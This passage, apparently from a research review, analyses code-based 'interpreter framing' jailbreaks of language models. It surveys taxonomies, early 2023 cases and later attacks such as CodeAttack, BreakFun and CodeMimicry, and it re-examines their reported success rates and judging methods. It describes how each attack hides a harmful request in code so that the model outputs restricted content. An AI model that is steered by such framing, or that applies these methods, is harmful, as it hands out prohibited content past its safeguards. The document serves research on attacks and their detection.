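It is harder to tell how common such prompts were. Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 prompts by technique, and it agreed with their labels about 75% of the time. Plain instructions, alone or in combination, appeared in almost every prompt. The paper gives two different answers for the next most common technique: prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions (in the text) and prompts that add a new instruction to the existing ones (in a caption). Neither technique depends on code, and extracting the secret key didn't require code either, since several teams did it with a prompt only two tokens long.

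### How published taxonomies file it

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website into ten patterns and grouped the patterns into three types. They put "program execution" under attention shifting, along with translation, logical reasoning and text continuation, and put role play under pretending. A pretending prompt changes the setting but still asks the forbidden question, which the model answers in character. An attention-shifting prompt also changes the task, so that the model produces the forbidden answer while continuing a story or executing a program. Interpreter framing fits this description well, but it was rare in the collection. Only five prompts (6.4%) used attention shifting of any kind, while 97.4% used pretending, and a prompt could belong to more than one type.

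*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also has a "program execution" pattern, but places it under structured response, a category for prompts that dictate the form of the reply. The main text describes the pattern as a harmful query inside a script that the model is to execute, which is close to interpreter framing. The summary table describes it as a reply in the format of code, which would also cover an ordinary request for a program. Two people applied the categories to 448 prompts with high agreement, so the difference from Liu and colleagues probably reflects a different sorting principle rather than careless labelling.

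Structured-response prompts made up 42 of the 448 prompts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 failed to refuse them about 20% of the time, the lowest rate of the five categories. The category combines program execution with translation and text continuation, and the figure counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so it doesn't measure how often interpreter framing succeeds.

Some more recent lists of jailbreak techniques have no entry for simulated execution. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, October 2025), a study of jailbreak detection, sorts techniques into seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning (here, planting misleading material in the conversation). None of these families includes simulated execution. *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, September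 2025), a survey, lists payload splitting, obfuscation and role-playing separately and has no entry for simulated execution either.

| Taxonomy | Closest entry | Filed under | How the entry differs from interpreter framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Program execution | Attention shifting | Little, though the description is brief |
| Yu and colleagues | Program execution | Structured response | May include requests for code |
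| Schulhoff and colleagues | Payload splitting | Task deflection | The joined text may be an instruction to follow |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Decomposition | Cognitive overload | The model recombines fragments, with or without code |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Indirect task deflection | Cognitive overload | The user asks for code that does something harmful |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Embedded prompting | Obfuscation | Code or data only hides the instruction |
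| Hill and colleagues | Payload splitting | Common attack techniques | The model reassembles a request and carries it out |

"Code injection" is a particularly confusing label because it has covered both attacks on apps that run model-written code and prompts, like the inflation example, in which no code ran. Learn Prompting's *code injection*, a page in an online guide to prompting, illustrates the label with MathGPT, an app that had a language model write Python to solve maths problems. Schulhoff and colleagues cite an attack on the same app as an example of the danger of running code that a model has written, and they recommend running such code on an isolated machine. That precaution does nothing against interpreter framing, where the model's text is the whole output.

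The choice of categories can affect detection. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 conversations that contained successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without a jailbreak taxonomy in its instructions and 78.0% with one. Because all 91 conversations were attacks, the test couldn't show whether the taxonomy also increased false alarms. It also couldn't show whether an entry for simulated execution would help, because the taxonomy didn't have one.

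## The first documented cases, 2023

Degrave's simulated terminal of December 2022 was harmless. On January 3, 2023, Kang and colleagues told OpenAI that they could use code-like prompts, among other tricks, to get its models to write hate speech and scams, and they published their paper in February. In March, an amateur jailbroke GPT-4 with a code-based prompt. By May, Liu and colleagues had tried to measure how often such prompts worked.

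Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the success rates from 2023 are not estimates for current models. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-003, one of the models that Kang and colleagues studied. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in September 2024, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026.

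### Splitting a request into strings

Kang and colleagues tested whether tricks from computer security would get past three OpenAI defences: an input filter, an output filter, and training that made the model answer a harmful request with something useless, such as a refusal. They wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams, and astroturfing (fake customer enthusiasm for a product). An attack succeeded in a scenario if it set off none of the defences.

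Indirection, the attack closest to interpreter framing, stored pieces of the request in string variables and relied on the model's program-like abilities, described earlier, to join them. Another attack, obfuscation, misspelled sensitive words or replaced them with synonyms.

The paper's example of their remaining attack, "virtualization," is a story told over several prompts, in which a character in a novel ends up writing the restricted text. Kang and colleagues compare the opening prompts to the start-up procedure of a virtual machine. The name is misleading because the story contains no code or interpreter, so the attack's perfect score isn't evidence about interpreter framing.

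Converting their percentages into scenarios gives these results:

| Category | Plain request | Split into strings | Typos and synonyms | Story over several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Astroturfing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

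Kang and colleagues report that splitting the request worked in 92% of the scenarios that OpenAI's defences blocked at first. Judging by their table, that was 11 of 12. The other 13 scenarios, including every scam and every piece of astroturfing, got past the defences as plain requests. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered those uses malicious.

The code may not have been what made the attack work. Typos and synonyms worked on all 12 blocked scenarios without any code, which suggests that particular words triggered the filters. The paper's example prompts also combine the split request with another device: they ask for a sample of what an imaginary, less restricted language model would return if it received the joined string. The attack therefore fits the definition of interpreter framing better than the inflation example did, since the restricted text is now the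 supposed output of a function. But the experiment never tested the parts separately, so the imaginary model could have contributed as much to the 92% as the split strings did.

The 92% rate also describes prompts that the researchers had already had a chance to revise. They needed fewer than ten attempts to write each one, which shows, as they argue, that the attacks required no special expertise. But because of those attempts, the rate is closer to how often the researchers could find a prompt that worked than to the chance that a first try succeeds.

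Kang and colleagues had people rate scam and phishing emails written by five models, because getting past a filter doesn't guarantee useful text. Each model wrote 50 emails, and three people rated each email. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's opening emails averaged 4.42 for convincingness, against 1.94 for GPT2-XL, a much older model. This supports their claim that better models write more persuasive scams. The ratings are weaker evidence that the attacks leave quality intact, because the study didn't compare emails from attack prompts with emails from plain ones. All the emails also came from the two categories in which 8 of 10 scenarios needed no attack.

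OpenAI replied to the disclosure on January 9. By the time the paper appeared, the company had updated its models, and many of the original prompts no longer worked. Kang and colleagues report that modified versions still worked, but give no success rate. They withheld the experiment's prompts because of the potential for misuse.

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested request splitting more carefully in *Jailbroken*. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own model to find weaknesses. GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in each request, and the attack broke up those words. The researchers switched off randomness in the models' replies and labelled the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it was on topic, whatever its quality.

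| Model | Plain request | Split request | Split request, unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 28% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 59% | 16% |

"Unclear" covers replies that were off topic or showed that the model hadn't understood. With 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so the figures are rough, but the gap between plain and split requests is far too large to result from rounding. These rates are well below 92%, but the two studies differ in their models, requests and rules for success, so the drop can't be attributed to better defences alone.

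The split requests did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues think the smaller model couldn't understand complicated inputs, though their evidence comes mainly from a different attack, which encoded the request in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Kang and colleagues had succeeded against models of about the same generation, possibly because their examples mostly split requests between phrases, leaving most words whole, while Wei and colleagues split the words themselves.

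### The GPT-4 simulator

Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, published a jailbreak that became known as the GPT-4 simulator. The user gives the model code in which one function stands for a language model, then asks what the program would output.

Albert told VentureBeat that the jailbreak wouldn't have been possible without inspiration from Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech. Albert took about a day to turn the idea into a form that would accept any question. Fewer than about 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models still worked on GPT-4.

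Kumar described the original idea in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. The user hides a request behind code, then asks for help with the code and a sample of its output, which contains the restricted text. This meets all three conditions for interpreter framing, and the output is open. Kang and colleagues had published examples a month earlier that used a function in much the same way, so the simulator was new mostly because it got past a newer model that resisted the older tricks.

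Vice calls interpreter framing "token smuggling", a name that Wei and colleagues treat as another term for splitting sensitive words into pieces. A prompt can use either technique without the other. Some early cases of interpreter framing therefore appear in the literature under a label that mostly refers to disguised words.

The evidence that the simulator worked consists of demonstrations. Albert posted one on Twitter in which GPT-4 gave instructions for hacking a computer. Kumar sent prompts to Vice and said they had produced violent and discriminatory replies. These accounts show that the method could work, but they don't include the number of attempts or GPT-4's responses to the same requests in plain English.

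When Vice ran Kumar's prompts a week later, some of the replies had changed. One prompt that had produced dangerous instructions now produced advice on recovering from addiction. Another reply began with an attack on atheists and ended with an appeal for tolerance. Vice concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched the jailbreak, and Kumar agreed that hate speech towards some minorities had become harder to get. A patch is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI didn't comment, and a few changed replies could also be due to chance. Albert told VentureBeat that jailbreaks usually lasted longer and that further training or a new model eliminated most of them.

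### Seventy-eight prompts from one website

Albert also ran Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, while visitors added their own and voted on which ones worked. Liu and colleagues took their 78 prompts from this site in the spring of 2023, so their sample leans towards jailbreaks that somebody had already found effective enough to share.

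Liu and colleagues picked eight uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited and wrote five questions for each. They put every question into every prompt, five times over, on two models:

78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 queries.

They used the default temperature of 1 and judged by hand whether each reply contained prohibited content. The fees came to $402.21.

In two of the eight scenarios, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, the models answered every question with or without a jailbreak, including one about the most effective way to target young voters. OpenAI's policy covered both topics. Liu and colleagues noticed this and drew no conclusions from the two scenarios, but kept them in their averages.

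Removing them lowers the jailbreaks' overall success rate from 87.2% to 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 74.6% to 66.1% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but its own counts show that this is the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo.) In the six remaining scenarios, GPT-4 gave prohibited content in response to only 8 of 150 plain requests (5.3%), so the jailbreaks clearly raised the rate.

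A rate of 66.1% is hard to reconcile with Albert's statement that fewer than 10% of the older jailbreaks worked on GPT-4. The site had several weeks after GPT-4's release to collect prompts written for it, which may partly explain the difference. Albert also didn't define what counted as working.

### Recalculating the rate for program execution

"Program execution" had the lowest success rate of the ten patterns in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy, at 69.0%. They found that ChatGPT sometimes misunderstood the prompt and explained what the program meant instead of answering the question inside it. These explanations were harmless, so the attempts counted as failures. But ChatGPT hadn't refused to answer, so such failures are poor evidence that safety training had covered the pattern. A model that better understood what the user wanted might have been easier to jailbreak.

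The 69.0% is also too high, for the same reason as the overall rates. It comes from 276 successes in 400 attempts, and 100 of those successes were in the two unrestricted scenarios. Without them, the rate is

(276 − 100) / (400 − 100) = 176 / 300 = 58.7%.

The same correction for character role play, the most common pattern, gives

(12,236 − 3,500) / (14,000 − 3,500) = 8,736 / 10,500 = 83.2%.

The gap between the two patterns grows from 18.4 percentage points to 24.5. Program execution stays in last place after the correction:

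| Pattern | Prompts (inferred) | Reported rate | Rate in the six restricted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | 62 | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| "Sudo" (administrator) mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
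| Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The numbers of prompts are inferred from the attempt counts. Five questions in five rounds make 25 attempts per prompt in each scenario, so program execution's 50 attempts per scenario suggest two prompts. The numbers add up to more than 78 because a prompt can belong to several patterns. This calculation allows for only one of the two models, so the rates by pattern probably don't cover both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

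The spreads that Liu and colleagues report for individual questions fit the same inference. For several questions, program execution averaged 2.5 successes out of five, with a spread of 2.5 either way. With two prompts, one must have succeeded all five times and the other never. By the same reasoning, one prompt succeeded every time and the other at most once for 16 of the 30 questions in the restricted scenarios.

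If the same prompt was the stronger one throughout, it succeeded in 139 of 150 attempts (93%), while the weaker one succeeded in 37 (25%). The tables don't identify the prompts, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, Liu and colleagues describe program execution as "consistently bad" in every scenario, but the numbers look more like an average of one prompt that usually worked and one that usually didn't.

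The two prompts also seem to have been of different kinds. One asked the model to guess the output of a Python function that took the forbidden question as its input, which is fairly pure interpreter framing. The paper's description of the collection implies that the other combined a program with some sort of pretence. The tables don't show which prompt did better, so even the direction of the result for pure interpreter framing is unknown.

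Prompts with a shared design could differ just as much. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which succeeded in between 93 and 200 of 200 attempts each. The oldest version did worst, which they attribute to OpenAI having learned to recognise it. A pattern's average can therefore depend on how recently somebody updated its prompts, and two prompts are too few to separate that from the effect of the code.

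## What the studies of 2024 to 2026 tested and found

From 2024 on, researchers tested code-based attacks on many more models than Liu and colleagues did, usually with a published list of goals and a language model as judge. Most of these attacks are close to interpreter framing but not clear examples of it. Of five methods published between 2024 and 2026 (CodeAttack, CodeChameleon, Task-in-Prompt, BreakFun and CodeMimicry), only BreakFun clearly meets all three conditions of the definition.

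### Unfinished programs and scrambled requests

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned each harmful request into an unfinished program that stores the request as data. The model has to complete code that recovers the request and fills a list with the steps for carrying it out, so the restricted content appears in the code the model writes. CodeAttack doesn't ask for the program's output, so it is closer to a request for the missing body of `marigold_advice` than to interpreter framing.

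The study covered eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and two sizes of Llama 2, and 520 goals from AdvBench. Each goal got one try at temperature zero. GPT-4 judged the replies and agreed with the majority vote of human labellers 95% of the time.

Ren and colleagues report that CodeAttack got past the safety training of all eight models more than 80% of the time, but no single version of the attack did this. One version kept the request as a single string, another split it into words in their normal order (a queue), and a third stored the words in reverse (a stack). Their average success rates were 51%, 68% and 78%. The rate is at least 80% for every model only when the best version is chosen for each. An attacker could try all three versions, but the result would then be a success rate for three tries.

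The attack's success rate depended heavily on the version used. Against Claude 2, it rose from 24% with the string to 84% with the stack, but against the smallest Llama 2 model, it fell from 88% with the queue to 54% with the stack. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models struggled to recover the request from a stack and tended to treat its first word as the whole task. As with the "program execution" prompts of 2023, some attacks failed because the model misunderstood the prompt, not because it refused.

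Plain requests provide a baseline for two of the models, Claude 2 and the late-2023 version of GPT-4. They succeeded 0% of the time on a subset of 50 goals, so the attack made a difference on both.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeChameleon*, scrambled the word order of each request and supplied a Python function for unscrambling it. The prompt instructed the model to decode the request and then work through further functions that plan and produce an answer, although none of the code was actually executed. On 820 harmful requests from three lists, with GPT-4 as the judge, the attack's success rate averaged 77.5% across seven models and reached 86.6% on the late-2023 GPT-4. The prompt also included plain-language instructions discouraging refusals, so the code and the scrambling may not account for all of the attack's success.

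CodeChameleon is harder to classify than CodeAttack because the same reply could be described as finishing an incomplete function or as reporting what the function would return. Lv and colleagues call it code completion, and on that description the attack fails the second condition. But the prompt also mentions executing the functions, and if the model is reporting what they would return, the attack meets all three conditions.

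Lv and colleagues also checked how accurately three Llama 2 models decoded the requests. Averaged over the models and four ways of scrambling, only about 4% of the decoded requests matched the original exactly, but GPT-4 judged that about 91% had the same meaning. An interpreter would have recovered the exact words every time. The models seem to have inferred what each request was about from its scrambled words, using the function as a guide. Removing the function lowered the success rate by 30 to 47 percentage points.

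The success rate also depended on the scrambling rule. On the largest Llama 2 model, it ranged from 46.2% to 74.5% across the four rules, and the highest figure is the one in the main results.

### Programs that rebuild part of a request

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, treat code as one of many ways to disguise a request. They call the general form a Task-in-Prompt attack. Let u be an unsafe prompt, E an encoding that makes it look harmless, and x_task the instructions for solving the resulting puzzle. The attack prompt x* and the model's reply y* are

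x* = x_task + E(u), y* = M(x*),

where M is the model and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. If S is the set of unsafe outputs and ε is a small threshold, the definition requires that

P(y ∈ S | u) < ε and P(y* ∈ S | x*) > ε.

The definition requires that the model almost never give unsafe output for the plain request and give it more often for the encoded one. This requirement is weak because, with ε at 1%, a prompt that works 2% of the time counts as an attack. Meeting the definition is therefore little indication of how dangerous an attack is.

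In the paper's main example, the encoding hides one revealing word and leaves the rest of the request readable. For the garden assistant, a program might output the word "marigold", and the prompt might then ask for advice on growing whatever plant the program outputs. The program determines that word, which is harmless on its own, but the assistant composes the forbidden advice afterwards. The Python version therefore fails the third condition, for the same reason as the inflation example.

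The ten encodings are the Caesar, Vigenère and Atbash ciphers, Morse code, the phonetic alphabet, old phone-keypad texting, Base64, binary, riddles and Python code. Berezin and colleagues combined each with four goals and three levels of hints to make the 120-prompt PHRYGE benchmark. The goals concerned counterfeit money, film piracy, self-harm and an abusive message. The researchers also tried each prompt with and without a phrase attributing the answer to somebody else. They tested six models and used one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, as the judge. In a manual check of 100 replies, the judge was right 92% of the time.

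They then tested a few encodings on JailbreakBench and compared them with existing attacks, including the past-tense attack, which rewrites a request as a question about the past.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Python code | 86% | 74% | 91% | 87% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 61% | 68% | 84% | 84% |
| Base64 | 54% | 45% | 70% | 73% |
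| Past tense | 82% | 51% | 84% | 72% |

Python did better than the other encodings on every model. On GPT-4o, though, it beat the past-tense attack, which contains no code, by only four percentage points.

The 86% for GPT-4o is much higher than the figures for the same model and encoding in the paper's appendix. The appendix's PHRYGE tables contain 24 results for Python on GPT-4o, covering the four goals, three hint levels and both wordings. These results range from 0% to 45% and average 21%.

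The change of goals may explain some of the gap, since Python's rate on GPT-4o varied from 3% for self-harm to 41% for the abusive message when the prompt didn't attribute the answer to anyone. Berezin and colleagues chose the best encodings after seeing the PHRYGE results, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Python wasn't the most effective encoding on GPT-4o. Riddles averaged 47%, more than twice Python's rate.

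The number of tries could account for nearly all of it. Berezin and colleagues report that successful Python attacks on GPT-4o in JailbreakBench took 3.7 queries on average, so they evidently sent some prompts more than once. Suppose that each query had a 20% chance of success and that they allowed nine. The share of goals with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁹ ≈ 87%,

and the successful attacks would have taken about 3.6 queries on average. Both numbers are very close to the reported ones. The paper doesn't state the limit on queries, and real goals differ in difficulty, so nine is only an illustration. But if something like this happened, the two sets of results agree: the 21% is roughly the chance that one query works, and the 86% is the chance that one of several does.

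This explanation does not account for the difference from plain requests. Successful plain requests to GPT-4o also took 3.7 queries on average, which suggests that plain requests were retried too, yet their success rate was only 3%.

### Asking what harmless code would print

BreakFun, which Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas published in October 2025 and later revised, most closely matches the definition. The prompt contains a harmless class definition, a template for objects with named fields, and asks what the program would print. The code gives the fields no values, so the model has to invent them, as with the `Postcard` object that had no message. The field names steer it towards the restricted content.

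BreakFun uses open output, and the restricted text appears in what the model presents as the program's result. The prompt assigns no role and leaves the harmful goal in readable English, whereas CodeChameleon and the Task-in-Prompt attacks disguise theirs.

The tests used the goals in JailbreakBench and 13 models with 7 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers ran seven open-weight models on their own machines and reached the other six through APIs. They made one deterministic attempt at each goal. In repeat runs, success rates stayed the same for ten models and varied by no more than about two percentage points for the other three.

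The scoring was more thorough than in the other four studies. Qwen3-max, a model from Alibaba, was the automatic judge because GPT and Gemini models often refused to classify the replies. Three experts then labelled every reply independently, and their majority vote decided the final result. The automatic judge's labels matched theirs 97.5% of the time.

The average success rate was 89%. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas put it at about 98% for the models they ran themselves and about 78% for those behind APIs:

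| Model | How the researchers ran it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B | Locally | 100% each |
| Gemma 3 12B | Locally | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Locally | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locally | 89% |
| Kimi K2 | API | 100% |
| Ernie 4.5 | API | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | API | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | API | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | API | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | API | 25% |

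Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas call the difference between the groups a "guardrail divide" and attribute it to the providers' safety systems. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without it, the API group's average rises from 78% to 89%, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's rate. The API models may still have had useful filters, especially against requests about physical harm and sexual content, which they resisted most. But an outside tester usually can't tell whether a provider's filter or the model's own training stopped a reply. The two groups also differ in size and maker.

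BreakFun reports no success rates for the same goals when asked as plain requests. This matters most for the small open models, some of which don't refuse reliably even without the code. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna 7B, an older model of similar size to Mistral and Zephyr, complied with 24% of plain harmful requests according to their strict judge. BreakFun's 100% success rate on a small model may therefore overstate the code's effect. This is less of a concern for a model like GPT-4.1 mini, though a plain-request baseline would have shown how much the code contributed.

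The researchers also prepared a different set of class definitions for each of JailbreakBench's ten harm categories, partly with the help of a language model. The 89% result therefore reflects some tailoring, and a single fixed prompt would probably do worse.

### An attacking model with five tries

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, September 2026) automated the tailoring of programs to harmful goals. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes an unfinished program for each goal, and the target model completes it. A judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. If the score is below 10, DeepSeek-R1 receives the failed attempt and writes a new program, for up to five rounds.

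The user asks the target for more code, so CodeMimicry fails the second condition, as CodeAttack does. The replies really were programs in most cases. Liang and colleagues extracted the Python code from successful replies and found that 97.1% of it ran without an error. (A program can run without error and still not do the harmful thing its author wanted, so this isn't a measure of danger.)

The attack succeeded in 385 of 400 combinations of model and goal (96.25%), covering 50 AdvBench goals and eight models, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded on the first try in 302 combinations (75.5%), and a second try raised the total to about 88%. The first-try rate is the appropriate one to compare with single-prompt attacks such as BreakFun, although the goals and judges also differ.

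On AdvBench, the rate was at least 90% for every target. On 70 goals from HarmBench, the average was almost unchanged at 96.07%, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 90% to 74% and the rate for GPT-4o rose from 90% to 99%.

The judge was GPT-5 chat, which was also one of the targets. On 300 replies from a dataset built for earlier work, it agreed with four security experts 90.25% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a list of refusal phrases. That is a reasonable result, but it doesn't show how accurately GPT-5 chat scores the unusual replies that CodeMimicry produces. The search also stops when the judge gives a reply 10 out of 10, so a mistaken 10 counts as a success.

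### Why reruns of the same attack disagree

BreakFun and CodeMimicry both reran CodeAttack and got lower success rates than CodeAttack had reported. The table groups the models in BreakFun's rerun by how the researchers ran them and gives each group's average, which shows where much of the drop came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is missing because its API was no longer available for the rerun.

| Version of CodeAttack | Original study, 8 models | BreakFun study, 7 local models | BreakFun study, 5 API models | BreakFun study, all 12 |
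|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 51% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Queue | 68% | 47% | 29% | 40% |
| Stack | 78% | 41% | 76% | 56% |

On the API models, the stack version scored 76%, almost the same as the 78% in the original study. The local models, all with 20 billion parameters or fewer, brought its overall average down to 56%. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas note that CodeAttack works only if the model can handle the code around the request, which fits the trouble that the smallest Llama 2 model had with the stack version in 2024. This probably isn't the whole explanation for the local models' lower scores, because every version, including the simple string, scored 8% or 9% on GPT-OSS 20B.

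BreakFun's lead over CodeAttack varies by model in the same way. On the local models, BreakFun averaged 97% and CodeAttack's stack version averaged 41%. On the five API models, the figures were 89% and 76%, and on Ernie 4.5 the gap was only two percentage points.

In the CodeMimicry study, CodeAttack averaged 28% on AdvBench and 20% on HarmBench. Liang and colleagues don't state which version they used when they describe the set-up. Their 28% is close to what the string and queue versions scored on the API models in the BreakFun study, and far from the stack version's 76%. On the most similar pair of models, CodeAttack scored 34% on GPT-4.1 in the CodeMimicry study, and 30%, 36% and 77% with the three versions on GPT-4.1 mini in the BreakFun study. A weaker version of the attack could therefore explain most of the difference between 56% and 28%. But this is only a plausible guess, because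 the two studies shared no models and used different goals and judges.

The studies used different rules to judge success. Liang and colleagues counted only replies with the maximum score, while Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas required usable detail. The original study used GPT-4 with a scoring prompt. *JailMeter* (2026), a study of jailbreak judges, tested that method on a separate set of replies, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge. Only 46% of the replies it marked as successes were real ones, and it missed 27% of the real successes. The weaker model and different replies may explain some of those errors, so the result doesn't disprove the 95% agreement in the original study, but it suggests that the method's accuracy isn't guaranteed with a different model or different replies.

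Older attacks don't always score lower when later studies rerun them. CodeChameleon averaged 77.5% in its own study and 85% in the CodeMimicry study, which used models that were mostly a year or more newer. In the later study, it scored 100% on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 48% on Llama 3.1 70B. With the same models and judge but the HarmBench goals, its average fell to 71%.

Despite these exceptions, each of these methods has the highest average in its own paper's main comparison of attacks. This is partly selection, since researchers have little reason to publish a new attack that does worse than existing ones. Researchers also know their own method best and can adjust it to the models and goals they plan to test, but they usually use rival prompts unchanged. For example, BreakFun had class definitions for each harm category, while CodeAttack had one general template.

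The number of tries can by itself determine which attack ranks first. On its first try, CodeMimicry succeeded on 75.5% of the AdvBench goals, compared with 85% for CodeChameleon and 78% for EquaCode, an earlier attack by two of CodeMimicry's three developers that combines equations with code completion. CodeMimicry moved ahead only through its later tries. Liang and colleagues gave five tries to the rival methods that, like CodeMimicry, revise their prompts. But a fixed template doesn't change after a failure, and with randomness switched off, resending it would normally produce much the same reply.

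Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing how many replies or searches each attack is allowed can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially led one built on nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When they allowed the fiction attack five replies instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

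The BreakFun study contains an exception to the pattern. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas compared BreakFun with EnumAttack, which uses grammar-constrained decoding, on two models for which EnumAttack's developers had published results. On Qwen2.5 32B, BreakFun scored 100% and EnumAttack 99%. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, BreakFun scored 68% and EnumAttack 92%, but EnumAttack, like other grammar attacks, requires a stronger threat model.

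### Independent replications and newer models

The reruns above came from researchers promoting a rival method, but Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had no attack of their own in the comparison they report in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers and, where available, the original code. They tested each one on a model from its original paper, with the same goals and, where practical, the same judge. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, although individual rates differed by an average of 5.7 points in either direction.

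The 30 do not include CodeAttack, CodeChameleon, Task-in-Prompt, BreakFun or CodeMimicry. The most similar attacks among them are EquaCode and QueryAttack, which expresses requests in a form like a database query. EquaCode's success rate rose from a published 87.1% on GPT-4o to 96.0%, and QueryAttack's rose from 82.2% on GPT-4 to 84.0%. Liang and colleagues also reran EquaCode on GPT-4o, with a different judge and fewer goals, and got 82%.

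The procedure was slightly biased towards confirming the published rates. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, the agents got another chance to improve it, but they got no such prompt when an attack exceeded that rate. The results are still good evidence that the high rates for code-like attacks weren't invented or limited to one research group. They are weaker evidence about other models, because each attack was retested under the conditions in which it had originally worked.

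Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. Attacks that wrap a request in a formal structure, such as code or a query, had an average success rate of 66%, the highest of five groups. These attacks averaged 65% on GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, compared with about 30% for all 30 attacks on that model. On GPT-OSS 120B they averaged 2%. The group contains only three attacks, so adding one more could change its average a lot.

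GPT-OSS 120B's resistance to CodeAttack doesn't show that it resists code-based attacks in general. CodeAttack had a similarly low success rate against the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, at 8% or 9%, but BreakFun succeeded against that model on 96% of goals. A developer who had tested GPT-OSS 20B only with CodeAttack would have thought it well protected against harmful requests in code.

Evidence about newer models is less direct. CodeMimicry appeared in September 2026, but its eight targets all date from 2025 or earlier. *aiXamine* (2026), a general safety benchmark, includes a test with requests in cipher. On a scale where 100 is the most robust, GPT-4o scored 65, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 scored between 96 and 100, so the newer models apparently resist this kind of disguise far better. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, Claude 4.5 scored 96, but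 GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar split. Fixed transformations of a prompt had success rates near zero on both models, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies did best. The study counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed, and it calculated rates per attempt rather than per goal. Its rates would therefore look low next to CodeMimicry's even if the attacks were equally effective.

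Neither study measures the effect of code framing on its own. If newer models resist fixed templates in general, CodeAttack's original prompts would probably do badly on them, and an adaptive method like CodeMimicry would have a better chance. BreakFun's success is harder to predict. It needs only one prompt but doesn't disguise the request, so a model that has learned to recognize requests hidden in ciphers hasn't necessarily learned to refuse it.

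## Whether the assigned role matters

A customer who asks what `marigold_advice` would print can also tell the assistant, "You are a Python interpreter." Developers could concentrate on prompts that assign such roles if that sentence is the main reason the jailbreak works. If the sentence makes no difference, a filter that looks for it will miss equally effective prompts that leave it out.

### The two positions

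On the first position, the role changes who the model takes to be speaking. The argument has three premises:

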